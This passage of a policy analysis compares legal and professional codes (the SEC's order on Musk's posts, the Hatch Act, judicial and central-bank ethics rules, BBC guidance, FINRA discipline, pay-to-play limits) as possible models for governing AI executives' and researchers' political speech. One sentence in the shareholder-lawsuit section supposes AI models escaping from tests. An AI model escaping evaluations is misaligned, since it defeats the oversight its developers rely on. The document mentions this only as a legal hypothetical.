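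The disputes continued despite the list. The SEC later wrote to Tesla that Musk had broken the order at least twice, with a post about making solar roofs and one from May 2020 that read "Tesla stock price is too high imo". Tesla answered that neither post had needed approval, and the SEC did not return to court. In November 2021 Musk asked his followers whether he should sell 10% of his Tesla shares, and the SEC demanded records of whether anyone had approved the poll.

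Musk then asked the court to end the order. He argued that it violated the First Amendment by restraining his speech in advance, and that the SEC was using it to harass him. A trial judge refused in 2022, and the Second Circuit agreed in 2023. It held that people may give up First Amendment rights in a settlement and that Musk could not reopen this one just because he had changed his mind. It also found no evidence that the SEC had acted in bad faith. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

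The order gave an outside body real power over an executive's speech, but only because an allegedly false statement had moved a share price and Musk had agreed to the terms. The appeals court did not decide whether the SEC could have imposed those terms on someone who refused them. The person who approved his posts worked for a company he ran, which may help explain why the order changed his behaviour so little.

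The topics in the order were all about business, so Musk did not need a lawyer's approval to endorse Donald Trump on X in July 2024. The order also concerned Tesla, so it did not cover his posts about xAI. If Amodei misled investors about a training delay, the SEC could seek similar terms for his posts about Anthropic's models. It would have no basis for asking him to clear his opinions on legislation, and a court would probably strike down such a term if he challenged it.

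### Removing or suing an executive

Directors have the most direct power over a chief executive. They can usually dismiss the executive at any time, subject to contract and employment law. In 2019 the board of McDonald's dismissed its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, over a consensual relationship with an employee that broke company policy. The company later learned of other relationships, sued him, and recovered cash and shares worth $105 million.

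Boards rarely punish political conduct in this way. In 2014 Brendan Eich resigned after less than two weeks as chief executive of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, because of protests over his $1,000 donation to a campaign against same-sex marriage in California. Mozilla said its board had wanted him to stay in another senior job. If the board had dismissed him for the donation, he might have sued under California's law on political activity.

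Nobody at SpaceX is likely to dismiss Musk. His special shares would let him elect a majority of the board, according to a March draft of SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Before the listing, the Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) wrote to the company to argue for equal voting rights.

At Anthropic, the seven founders, including Amodei, share a block of 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and any four of them decide how to use it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors (The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026)). The founders therefore cannot choose the whole board, and the Trust's four directors could in principle outvote the other three and dismiss Amodei.

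Shareholders who think an executive has harmed the company can try to sue on its behalf. In *In re McDonald's* (2023), a Delaware judge held that officers, like directors, must make an honest effort to monitor problems within their area of responsibility and report warning signs. The case concerned David Fairhurst, McDonald's head of human resources, who had allegedly ignored widespread sexual harassment and taken part in it. The claim against him failed because the court decided that the board was capable of judging whether to sue him.

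This duty could matter a great deal for AI safety. If a head of safety at Anthropic deliberately ignored signs that its models were escaping from tests, shareholders might have a claim. Such a claim would hardly ever apply to an essay or a lawful donation, because it requires bad faith and neither shows that an officer ignored a danger. It could apply to an executive who knowingly had the company make illegal campaign contributions.

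Delaware courts are also reluctant to second-guess a company's politics. Disney opposed a Florida law restricting classroom teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity, and Florida responded by taking away the company's control of the special district around its theme parks. A shareholder then demanded Disney's records. In *Simeone v. Walt Disney* (2023), the judge rejected the demand, holding that directors may decide whether a company should speak on public issues, even when this carries risks. Anthropic could probably defend its support for AI regulation in the same way.

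Suing is harder still at SpaceX, which is incorporated in Texas. Its shareholders need 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the offer price, to sue on the company's behalf. Its bylaws also send most disputes with executives to a special Texas court, or to arbitration if the courts reject that arrangement, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026). The bylaws ban class actions as well, but none of these restrictions bind the SEC.

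### Anthropic's mission and its Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

The people who are supposed to benefit cannot enforce that purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance these interests, and they normally need at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough if that is less. The listing therefore made it much easier to qualify, since 2% of Anthropic was worth about $22 billion at the offer price, but about 20,600 shares would have been enough after the first day's trading. A small investment fund or many Anthropic employees could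 afford that.

Winning such a lawsuit would be much harder. Directors meet their duty if their decision is informed, free of personal conflicts and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it. A shareholder who disliked Amodei's call for a slowdown would have to explain why it conflicted with responsible development. One who wanted him to go further would have to show that the directors had failed to weigh the company's purpose at all. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests.

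The Trust has more practical power, because it can both appoint and remove the directors it elects, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. It could choose directors who wanted Amodei to stay out of elections, and they could tell him to stop donating or leave the company, subject to the same California law. The trustees cannot discipline him themselves, and Anthropic describes their role as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. The founders and employees can also overrule the Trust by voting together, according to Zvi. The Trust therefore offers some independence from Amodei, unless his co-founders and the staff vote together to support him.

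### OpenAI's undertakings to two states

OpenAI began as a charity, so the attorneys general of California, where it operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could challenge its plan to restructure. In October 2025 they agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI. The business became a public benefit corporation controlled by the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation.

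Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's charity appoints the company's directors and may remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the charity's board can stop a model's release. The memorandum also requires OpenAI to have "robust" conflict-of-interest policies, publish a yearly report on its mission and send senior staff to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco.

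Parts of this arrangement have worked. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring. But the coalition found no public evidence that the charity had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Nine of the charity's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. The second director who sits only on the charity's board, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, was appointed in September 2026, six weeks before the deadline for adding one.

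The undertakings contain no rule on executives' speech or politics, so the attorneys general could not use them to stop Greg Brockman's donations to Leading the Future. The requirement for conflict-of-interest policies gives the attorneys general a basis to ask at a quarterly meeting how OpenAI handles such gifts, but the memorandum does not specify what the policies must contain.

The duty to consider only the mission might cover the company's lobbying. If OpenAI's board decided to oppose a law requiring safety tests, an attorney general could argue that the decision concerned safety, so the directors had to ignore its effect on profits. OpenAI could answer that the duty covers only how it builds and releases models. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it defines "safety and security". Even under the broader reading, the duty would bind directors making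 decisions for OpenAI, not an executive spending his own money.

Charity law also bars US charities of OpenAI's type from supporting or opposing candidates, and a charity that breaks this rule can lose its tax exemption. Its leaders may still endorse or fund candidates as individuals, as long as they do not use the charity's name or resources. Brockman paid for his donations with his own money. If he had used the Foundation's, California and Delaware could have acted against the misuse of charitable funds.

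## Codes for civil servants, judges, central bankers and broadcasters

Securities and company law barely restrict an executive's opinions on AI policy. Several older institutions have codes that restrict such opinions directly, because people of every political view have to trust their officials, judges and news presenters. Most of these codes control junior staff better than leaders, and bans on specific acts have usually been easier to enforce than a general duty to be impartial.

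| Who is bound | What counts as a breach | Who can report it | Who decides | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK civil servants | Partisan conduct at work; unapproved politics or media contact | Other civil servants, if the case is to reach the Civil Service Commission | The department; the Commission can make findings | Discipline or dismissal by the department |
| US federal employees | Partisan activity at work; running in partisan elections; seeking political donations | Anyone | A tribunal, or the President for senior officials | Reprimand, suspension, removal, a fine or a temporary ban |
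| US federal judges below the Supreme Court | Endorsing or funding candidates; commenting on pending cases | Anyone | Other judges | Censure or a temporary stop on new cases |
| US Supreme Court justices | Much the same | The code provides no complaints process | Each justice | None in the code |
| Federal Reserve policymakers | Discussing monetary policy in a quiet period; holding banned investments | Anyone for speech; mainly ethics staff for investments | The Federal Reserve; the President for removing a governor | Reprimand or loss of office |
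| BBC presenters | Depends on the role; strictest in news | Anyone | The BBC | Warning, suspension or loss of work |

### British civil servants

The Civil Service Code binds permanent and temporary officials, but not contractors or consultants. *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, Section 7* (2010) requires the government to have a code that mandates objectivity and impartiality, although it may exempt special advisers, who are political appointees. *The Civil Service code* defines impartiality as acting on the merits of each case and serving governments of different parties equally well. Officials need a minister's permission for any contact with the media. The code is part of their contract, so a department can discipline or dismiss them for breaking it.

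A separate management code (UK government, 2015) restricts officials' political activity outside work. It bans senior officials from national political activity, which includes speaking in public on matters of national political controversy, but leaves industrial and non-office staff free to take part. Those in between need permission, and even then they must comment with moderation and avoid controversies that involve their own ministers. A frontier developer that copied this scheme would restrict its executives most and its junior engineers least, whereas companies usually do the opposite.

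An official who thinks that a colleague has broken the code must normally complain to the department before going to the Civil Service Commission, an independent body. The Commission can demand information from the people involved, but under *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, Section 9* (2010) it can only recommend what happens next. It has the final say on whether a breach occurred but cannot dismiss or fine anyone, as the Institute for Government's *Civil Service Code* explains. The Civil Service Commission (2026) told officials in July that only civil servants may complain, and only about conduct that concerns their public duties.

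Very few complaints meet these conditions. Three of the 120 that the Commission received in 2023–24 were valid (Markson, 2024, *Just 2.5% of civil service code appeals made last year were valid*). The Commission turned away another 196 between January and November 2025 and investigated none that year or the year before, according to its chief executive (Owen, 2025, *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends*). Departments may be dealing with most breaches themselves, or officials may not understand how to complain. In either case, the employer does the day-to-day enforcement.

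The code is weakest when the problem is a minister, because ministers manage the civil service. In 2020 the government proposed a bill that could have broken international law, so the officials working on it might have breached the code. Mark Sedwill, then head of the civil service, told them that working on it would not breach the code, because the government's law officers considered the bill legal. An official who still objects after going through the complaints process has little choice but to resign.

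### The Hatch Act

The Hatch Act, passed in 1939, covers most civilian employees of the US executive branch but restricts a narrower range of conduct. It defines political activity as activity aimed at the success or failure of a partisan candidate, a party or a partisan group, according to the Office of Special Counsel's *Special Counsel Dellinger Announces Updates to OSC's Hatch Act Enforcement* (2024). Employees may not do this on duty or in a federal workplace, or use their official authority to influence an election. They may ask for political donations in very few circumstances. Most can still donate and campaign in their own time.

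This definition does not cover arguments about policy. An official who publicly supported a bill on AI testing would not break the Hatch Act unless she tied the bill to a candidate or party, although her agency might have other rules on speaking to the press.

Anyone can file a Hatch Act complaint with the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates and can prosecute most employees before the Merit Systems Protection Board, a three-member tribunal. The Board can reprimand, suspend, fine or remove employees, or ban them from federal employment for up to five years. Resigning does not necessarily end a case. Government Executive's *Office of Special Counsel resumes Hatch Act enforcement against former feds* (2025) reports that the Office began bringing cases against former employees again after a judge at the Board ruled that the Board could hear them. The Board cannot dismiss people who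 have already left, but the possibility of a ban still gives it some power over them.

The process works fairly well when an ordinary employee commits an obvious breach. In one case that the Office of Special Counsel settled, an employee giving a patient a mental health test on Election Day repeatedly praised a presidential candidate and told the patient he hoped she would reconsider her views (*OSC Highlights Recent Hatch Act Enforcement Actions*, 2026). Few disputes reach a ruling. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026) records four initial decisions and one final Board decision in Hatch Act cases that year.

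### Kellyanne Conway and the President's aides

In June 2019 the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) reported that Kellyanne Conway, a counselor to President Trump, had broken the Hatch Act many times by disparaging Democratic presidential candidates in interviews and on social media while speaking in her official capacity. It had already found that she broke the Act twice during a 2017 Senate race in Alabama. Two weeks before the 2019 report, Conway had told a reporter, "Let me know when the jail sentence starts." The OSC called her a "repeat offender" and recommended that Trump remove her (*OSC Finds Kellyanne Conway Repeatedly Violated the Hatch Act*, 2019).

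The Office had clear evidence and a specific rule, but it treated the President as the only person who could discipline her. *OSC Recommends Trump Fire Kellyanne Conway For Hatch Act Violations* (Talking Points Memo) quotes the Office's view that the Board would almost certainly have removed any other employee with the same record. The Washington Times (2019) reported that the White House accused the Special Counsel, Henry Kerner, of political bias. Trump ignored the Office's recommendation to fire her. He had little reason to punish an aide for attacking his opponents. The board of an AI company would have a similar conflict if its chief executive broke a conduct code by campaigning for a law that helped the business.

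Hampton Dellinger, a later Special Counsel, tried to close this gap in May 2024. He announced that his office would take cases against White House staff to the Board, because he found nothing in the statute that exempted them from its penalties (Government Executive, 2024). Trump fired him in February 2025. The office then retreated from his policy, according to *Under temporary leadership, OSC reverses progress on Hatch Act*, by the watchdog group CREW.

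The Board also could not issue final decisions on appeals between January 2017 and March 2022, or between March and October 2025, because it had fewer than the two members it needs (Bednar, 2026, *The Merit Systems Protection Board's Independence Is Dead*). It has lost much of its independence as well. To protect the Board's members, Congress had allowed the President to remove them only for serious failings. Trump removed the chair, Cathy Harris, anyway, and a federal appeals court upheld his decision. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear her case (Mealey's, 2026, *U.S. High Court Denies Petition By MSPB Member Seeking Removal Review*). A day earlier, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it had ruled that the President could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause.

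One member's recusal can also stop a two-member Board from ruling. Bloomberg Government's *Workers Stymied as Civil Service Board Punts Complaints* (2026) found that this had happened in about 40% of employees' appeals since the Board regained its quorum. Wagner's *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals* (2026) reports that the government has since decided to move several types of appeal from the Board to its own personnel office.

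Enforcement against ordinary employees continues. In August 2026 the Office filed complaints against two of them for allegedly running for office and seeking donations despite warnings. On the day of those filings, according to Government Executive's *‘Glaring violations’ of the Hatch Act by senior Trump officials* (2026), CREW complained that five investigations of senior officials had been open for more than 10 months. By late October, complaints had named at least nine of the 15 Cabinet secretaries over their part in Republican campaigns, though IBTimes UK's *Nine of Trump's 15 Cabinet Secretaries Accused of Breaking Federal Law* notes that nobody had established a violation.

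Some of these disputes concern statements made in a personal capacity. At a rally for an Alaskan senator, Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, said he was speaking for himself, but he also promised to work with the senator to bring faster internet access to the state. His listeners could not separate him from his office, just as Californian legislators cannot separate Greg Brockman from OpenAI.

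### What a government may forbid its own staff to say

Several Supreme Court cases define the limits of a government's extra power over its own employees' speech. In *Civil Service Commission v. Letter Carriers* (1973), the Court upheld the Hatch Act's limits on campaigning. It accepted that the public needs an administration that is, and appears, politically neutral, and that employees need protection from bosses who might press them to campaign. The second reason could apply equally to a junior engineer whose company president is raising money for a super PAC.

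Opinions on public questions get more protection. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the Court ruled for a teacher whose school had dismissed him for criticising its spending in a letter to a newspaper. It weighed his interest in commenting as a citizen against the school's interest in running efficiently. But *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) held that public employees have no First Amendment protection for what they say as part of their official duties, because a government may control the work it pays for.

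*United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (1995) is the case most directly relevant to a written code. Congress had banned federal employees from accepting payment for speeches and articles. The Supreme Court refused to enforce the ban against most of them. It held that a rule deterring speech by thousands of people in advance needs a stronger justification than punishing one person for something they said, and the government had little evidence that ordinary employees were abusing these payments.

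Fifteen employees of the Environmental Protection Agency said that it unlawfully suspended them for signing a "declaration of dissent" from the administration's policies (Mehta, 2026, *EPA Staff Challenge Suspensions Over Critical Open Letter*). They took their complaints to the Office of Special Counsel, which also protects federal whistleblowers. If such a dispute reached a court, it would probably apply the *Pickering* test, so the employees would have a constitutional argument that private-sector researchers lack.

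### Judges

American judges generally may not endorse candidates, give money to campaigns or hold office in a party. Many states elect their judges, however, and voters want to know what the candidates think. Minnesota used to forbid judicial candidates to announce their views on disputed legal or political issues. The Supreme Court struck down the rule by five votes to four in *Republican Party of Minnesota v. White* (2002).

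Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion depended on what "impartiality" means. If it means treating both sides in a case alike, Minnesota's rule restricted the wrong speech, because it covered statements about issues rather than about the people who might appear in court. If it means having no opinions about the law, he thought it undesirable, because a judge without any would probably be unqualified. If it means being willing to change one's mind, the rule did little to ensure it, because a candidate could have published the same views the day before entering the race.

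An impartiality rule for AI researchers would raise the same questions. Researchers do not decide cases between two sides, and one who had no view on whether advanced AI is dangerous would not know the subject very well. It is reasonable to ask researchers to be open-minded, but their silence is poor evidence that they are.

Courts have been more willing to uphold rules about specific acts. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money, again by five votes to four. Florida only had to show that the candidate had signed a letter asking for donations, without deciding whether her opinions were balanced.

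State commissions investigate state judges, and most states can remove a judge in serious cases. Anyone may file a complaint against a federal judge below the Supreme Court, and other judges decide it. They can censure the judge or temporarily stop assigning him new cases, but only Congress can remove him, by impeachment.

A 2024 dispute shows how a conduct code can be enforced when someone has the authority to hear complaints. Michael Ponsor, a federal judge in Massachusetts, wrote in The New York Times that Justice Samuel Alito had been foolish to let flags associated with the effort to overturn the 2020 election fly at his homes. A conservative group complained about the essay. A senior judge from another region found that Ponsor had broken the code for federal judges, and Ponsor apologised.

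No equivalent process existed for Alito. The Supreme Court had adopted its first code in November 2023, after reports that Justice Clarence Thomas had accepted luxury travel from a wealthy friend without disclosing it. The code restricts political activity in much the same terms as the lower courts' code, but it gives nobody the job of investigating breaches, and each justice decides whether to withdraw from a case. Alito said his wife had flown the flags, and he did not withdraw from the cases about the election. Justice Elena Kagan has suggested a panel of experienced judges could enforce the code. Opponents of outside enforcement worry that politicians and litigants would use it to pressure the Court.

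### Central bankers

Policymakers at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, often debate policy in public. They may say whether they think interest rates should rise or fall if they make clear that they speak for themselves and reveal nothing confidential. They may not publicly discuss the economy or monetary policy from the second Saturday before each rate-setting meeting until the Thursday after it. This quiet period applies whatever opinion they hold, and anyone can identify a breach by checking the date.

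An AI company could easily copy the idea by banning staff from posting about a new model in the days before its release. But that is when a warning about the model would be most useful, so the company would need an exception for safety concerns.

The Federal Reserve's most serious recent ethics scandal was about investments. Financial disclosures published in September 2021 showed that Robert Kaplan, president of the Dallas Reserve Bank, had made several share trades of more than $1 million each in 2020, while the central bank was rescuing financial markets. Eric Rosengren of the Boston Reserve Bank had traded in property funds while warning publicly about commercial property. Both left within weeks, although Rosengren cited his health. The vice chair, Richard Clarida, resigned in January 2022 after correcting his record of trades made just before the rescue began. The central bank's inspector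 general later found that none of the three had broken the law, but that Kaplan's and Rosengren's trading had created an appearance of a conflict of interest.

The rules the Federal Reserve adopted in February 2022 ban senior officials from buying individual shares or holding individual bonds and cryptocurrencies. Officials must give 45 days' notice before most trades, get approval and keep an investment for at least a year. The Federal Reserve chose to limit what officials own, which staff can check against financial records, rather than tell them to speak more even-handedly about markets.

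This approach addresses the complaint that AI companies' staff profit from the laws they recommend. It would also be very expensive for the staff, because much of their pay is in their employer's shares. A company that wanted its policy staff to meet the central bank's standard would have to pay them in cash.

Federal Reserve governors have unusually strong job security. They serve for up to 14 years, and the President may remove them only for cause. Trump tried to remove Lisa Cook in August 2025, alleging mortgage fraud, which she denies. On the day it allowed him to fire an FTC member in *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court voted five to four to let Cook stay for the time being (Bomboy, 2026; DLA Piper, 2026). The administration had not given her a chance to argue her case (Bomboy, 2026). The majority treated the Federal Reserve as an exception because of the historical tradition of independent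 monetary policy (Jones Day, 2026). A governor can therefore give an unwelcome opinion on interest rates with little fear of dismissal, while most AI researchers have less protection if they criticize their own company's plans.

### The BBC and Gary Lineker

The BBC's royal charter requires it to provide impartial news, and its guidelines bar news staff from revealing their opinions on politics or public policy, even on personal accounts. The rules for other presenters used to be vaguer. Guidance from 2020 gave well-known people outside news an "additional responsibility" because of their public profile, but didn't specify what they could say.

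Gary Lineker, a former footballer who presented the BBC's main football programme, *Match of the Day*, tested that wording on 7 March 2023 when he called a government bill on asylum seekers "immeasurably cruel" and compared the language around it to that of 1930s Germany. Three days later the BBC took him off the air. Fellow presenters and commentators refused to work without him, and that Saturday's programme ran for 20 minutes with no presenter or commentary. The BBC reinstated him on 13 March, apologised for the confusion its guidance had caused and ordered an independent review.

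John Hardie, a former head of the news company ITN, led the review, and the BBC published new guidance in September. Presenters outside news may now express views on issues and policies. Those who front flagship programmes may not endorse or attack a political party, criticise the character of individual politicians, or comment on matters of political debate during an election campaign. These extra limits apply while their series is on air and for two weeks before and after. The BBC made its rule enforceable mainly by no longer trying to stop presenters from arguing about policy, the kind of speech that people complain about at AI companies.

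Lineker also won because he was popular and his colleagues supported him. OpenAI's staff similarly supported Sam Altman when its board dismissed him. Public criticism can still force a star out, though. Lineker left the BBC in May 2025 after sharing a post about Zionism illustrated with a rat, an image the Nazis used to represent Jews. He apologised and said he had not noticed the rat.

Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, played almost no part in the 2023 dispute because it regulates what broadcasters air, not what presenters post online. For breaches in programmes, it can fine the BBC up to £250,000 or revoke a commercial channel's licence. In October 2024 it fined GB News, a right-leaning channel, £100,000 over a programme in which the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, answered questions with little challenge. The following February, the High Court held Ofcom to its own rules when it overturned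 the regulator's findings against the channel in a separate dispute about a politician presenting news.

Until 1987, the US fairness doctrine required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and air contrasting views. The Supreme Court upheld it in *Red Lion v. FCC* (1969), partly because there were too few radio frequencies for everyone who wanted one. Five years later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, the Court struck down a law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. Personal websites and posts on X are not scarce in the way that frequencies were, so a court would probably treat a rule requiring AI staff to present contrasting views more like the newspaper law.

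### Why some of these codes hold

Most of the people these codes cover hold public office. They use public powers and accept limits on their political activity when they take the job. Governments can also write those limits into law, as the UK and US have done. An engineer at Anthropic holds no such office, and no statute makes her answerable for her opinions to anyone but her employer.

Career officials give up some political freedom, but secure tenure makes this fairer because a new government cannot dismiss them for having served the last one. In the US, however, about 50,000 federal employees in policy jobs became liable to at-will dismissal in March 2026, according to National Law Review's *The Fox is Now Guarding the Hen House* (2026), an opinion piece that opposes the change. They must still obey the Hatch Act, which limits their political activity. An AI company that imposed an impartiality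 rule on at-will staff would also be asking them to give up some freedom without offering job security in return.

Tenure does not make a code easier to enforce. Supreme Court justices have the most secure jobs in this comparison and the weakest code. Enforcing it would require someone outside the Court to judge them, just as enforcing the rules against Conway required someone other than Trump. No outside body can decide whether an AI company's employee has broken the company's rules on speech. A company could appoint an independent panel, but it could also ignore the panel's findings or abolish it, unless a contract or a law prevented that.

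Companies could easily copy only one feature of these codes, the narrow definition of a breach. They could ban donations above a certain size, require staff to disclose their shares or set quiet periods. Such rules would not cover much of what critics object to. An essay like Dario Amodei's can influence Congress without endorsing a candidate, revealing a secret or breaking a quiet period.

### Does power over policy justify similar duties?

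Supporters of an impartiality rule can reply that it should depend on a person's influence, not on whether they hold public office. Central bankers accept restrictions because their decisions affect everyone, and the same is increasingly true of the people who decide what the most capable AI models can do. Legislators also depend on these people for advice, much as ministers depend on civil servants. People in private employment can have public duties too. GB News is a private company but must follow impartiality rules, and lawyers and stockbrokers accept limits on their speech in return for a licence.

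This is a good argument for disclosing and limiting financial interests, but a weaker one for requiring silence. When a British official keeps quiet about a bill, ministers whom voters can remove still have to defend it, whereas an OpenAI researcher's silence leaves the company's executives and lobbyists to speak, and voters can't remove them. A judge's bias also directly harms the person who loses the case, but legislators can ignore a biased researcher or ask another one.

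The argument is strongest for chief executives, who have the most influence over policy and over their companies' models. But an employer's code is least likely to restrain them.

Governments could avoid some of these problems by attaching the duty to a public role. A researcher who joined an official advisory committee, or spent a year working for a regulator, could agree to declare her shares, stay out of decisions about her own company and keep quiet while the committee was deliberating. The government could remove her if she broke the agreement, even if her employer objected. She could still publish her opinions about AI policy once the work was done.

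## Licensing bodies and industry self-regulators

An outside body can discipline someone at a private company if it controls whether that person may work in the industry. Stockbrokers, lawyers and doctors need permission to practise, and a regulator can withdraw it even if their employer wants to keep them. Nobody needs permission to build AI models. Several proposals from 2026 would create an AI regulator, but they concern models and companies and would hardly affect individual staff.

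### How FINRA disciplines a broker

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates US brokerage firms and their roughly 600,000 registered brokers. It is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a government agency's supervision. Its members fund it, and federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join.

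FINRA's rules bind each broker personally. Before a broker can start work, her firm must send FINRA an application covering her past jobs, any criminal record and any customer complaints. She must also give her fingerprints and pass an exam. She signs an agreement to obey FINRA's rules, whereas an AI researcher signs agreements only with her employer.

FINRA may investigate after a customer complains, after a firm reports a problem or during a routine inspection. It can order a broker to hand over documents and testify, and can bar her from the industry if she refuses. Unlike Jacob Coxon, she cannot escape the rules by resigning, because FINRA can generally still charge her for two years after she leaves.

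If FINRA's enforcement staff file a complaint against a broker, it is heard by a FINRA hearing officer and two other panelists, drawn mainly from the industry, according to FINRA's *Adjudications & Decisions*. The panel must give written reasons and consult published guidelines on sanctions. The broker can appeal to a national FINRA committee, and the sanction does not apply while that appeal is pending. She can then appeal to the SEC and after that to a federal court, though most brokers settle long before this.

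The panel can censure, fine, suspend or bar her. A bar is much more serious than losing her job, because no other member firm may hire her. Fines are weaker, since FINRA cannot enforce them against people who have left the industry, according to *An Introduction to FINRA Enforcement Proceedings*. FINRA uses these powers mostly against individuals. All eight disciplinary decisions it listed from December 2025 to mid-April 2026 named at least one person, and only one also named a firm.

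### What "balanced" means for a broker

FINRA enforces Rule 2210, which requires firms' communications to be fair and balanced. This suggests that an impartiality rule might work in a private industry. Communications must also include every important fact and give readers a sound basis for judging an investment, according to FINRA's *Communications with the Public*. The rule forbids exaggerated claims and projections of performance. A senior member of the firm must approve most advertising and other material for ordinary investors before the firm uses it.

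"Balanced" here means that a broker who describes how much an investment could earn must also describe how much it could lose. She does not have to give both sides of a debate about tax policy. A panel can compare her words with the investment's terms, and it has decades of earlier decisions to follow. If she posts in support of a banking bill without promoting anything her firm sells, the rule hardly affects her.

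FINRA has also applied its standards to brokers' own social media accounts. In 2010 it suspended a California broker for a year and fined her $10,000, partly because she promoted the chip maker AMD on Twitter without disclosing that she and her family owned its shares. FINRA considered the tweets unbalanced. Brokers who recommend a security in a public appearance must also disclose any financial interest in it.

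An AI company or regulator could copy the duty to disclose shareholdings, but the rest would be harder to copy. FINRA's *221. Communications with the Public*, a related rule for firms that help companies raise capital, prohibits any "exaggerated or unwarranted claim, opinion or forecast". A panel can check whether a profit forecast has a reasonable basis in the company's accounts. There are no equivalent accounts for checking Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction, and a panel of AI executives would be poorly placed to decide whether it was unwarranted.

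### The SEC's supervision and the *Alpine* case

FINRA's power to end a career depends on the SEC, the government agency that approves its rules, reviews its disciplinary decisions and can overturn them. Andrew Tuch, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, told Le360, a Moroccan news site, that all the rules governing FINRA were either passed by Congress or made under SEC supervision.

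In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm until the SEC had a chance to review the expulsion. FINRA had accused the firm, Alpine, of charging customers improper fees, and used a fast procedure under which the expulsion could have taken effect before that review. The court held that expulsion without this supervision probably gave a private body too much government power. According to Notice & Comment, a Yale law blog, the judges treated expulsion differently from other sanctions because it would force the company to close, and a later review could not reverse that.

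The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025. On the same day, FINRA proposed giving firms more time to seek SEC review, according to Cahill's *Supreme Court Declines to Review Alpine Securities Challenge* (2025). AltsWire reports that the SEC must now review an expedited expulsion before it takes effect. In April 2026, a federal judge rejected most of Alpine's remaining constitutional claims and ruled that Alpine would have to take its claim about the right to a jury directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026).

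FINRA therefore keeps nearly all its powers. But if Congress created a body that AI companies had to join and let it expel them, Congress would probably have to give an agency the final say on expulsions. The same may be true of barring individuals, although *Alpine* concerned only a firm.

Even with the SEC's backing, FINRA has a mixed record. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, considered its fines too low to make some large firms invest in compliance. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted" but labelled none in the first year, while a consulting firm that works with securities lawyers counted at least 13 that deserved the label.

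### Pay-to-play rules

Finance also provides the best precedent for limiting political donations by people in private companies. Officials often choose which banks sell a city's bonds and which firms invest a state's pension fund. In the early 1990s bond dealers commonly gave money to the politicians who could hire them, a practice known as pay-to-play. Regulators responded by letting dealers donate but barring those who did from doing the business the politicians could award.

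| Rule | Whose donations count | Donation allowed per election | What happens above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule G-37 (1994) | Municipal bond dealers and certain staff | $250 from an individual to an official she can vote for; otherwise nothing | No negotiated bond business with that official's government for two years |
| SEC Rule 206(4)-5 (2010) | Investment advisers, their executives and staff who seek government clients | $350 from an individual to an official she can vote for; $150 to others | No pay from that government for two years |
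| FINRA Rule 2030 (2017) | Brokers who seek government clients for advisers, and certain staff | Same as the SEC rule | No pay for that work for two years |

Suppose an investment firm manages $400 million for a state's pension fund and charges 0.5% a year, or $2 million. One of its executives gives $1,000 to a candidate for governor, who would appoint some of the fund's trustees. She can vote in the election, so her limit is $350. Because she exceeded it, the firm loses two years of fees, or $4 million. It may also have to keep managing the money for free until the state finds a replacement.

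A $350 donation would not have triggered the ban. If she lived in another state, however, the limit would have been $150, and the same donation would have triggered it. The SEC does not have to prove that she wanted anything in return or that the governor knew about the gift. In 2024 it fined Wayzata, a Minnesota investment firm, $60,000 because an employee had given $4,000 to a candidate for an office with influence over the state's investments.

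The rules are easy to enforce because campaign donations are mostly public and the limits are exact. They also give employers a strong reason to supervise staff, since a single donation could lose the firm a client. Many financial firms therefore require staff to get approval before making any campaign donation.

### Why courts upheld the limits

William Blount, a bond dealer who chaired the Alabama Democratic Party, argued that Rule G-37 violated his freedom of speech. He lost in *Blount v. SEC* (1995). The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., found that the government had a compelling interest in protecting investors and honest dealers from corruption, and that the rule restricted little else. Dealers could still make small donations, give speeches and campaign for votes. (In 2009 Blount pleaded guilty to bribing an Alabama politician to win bond business.)

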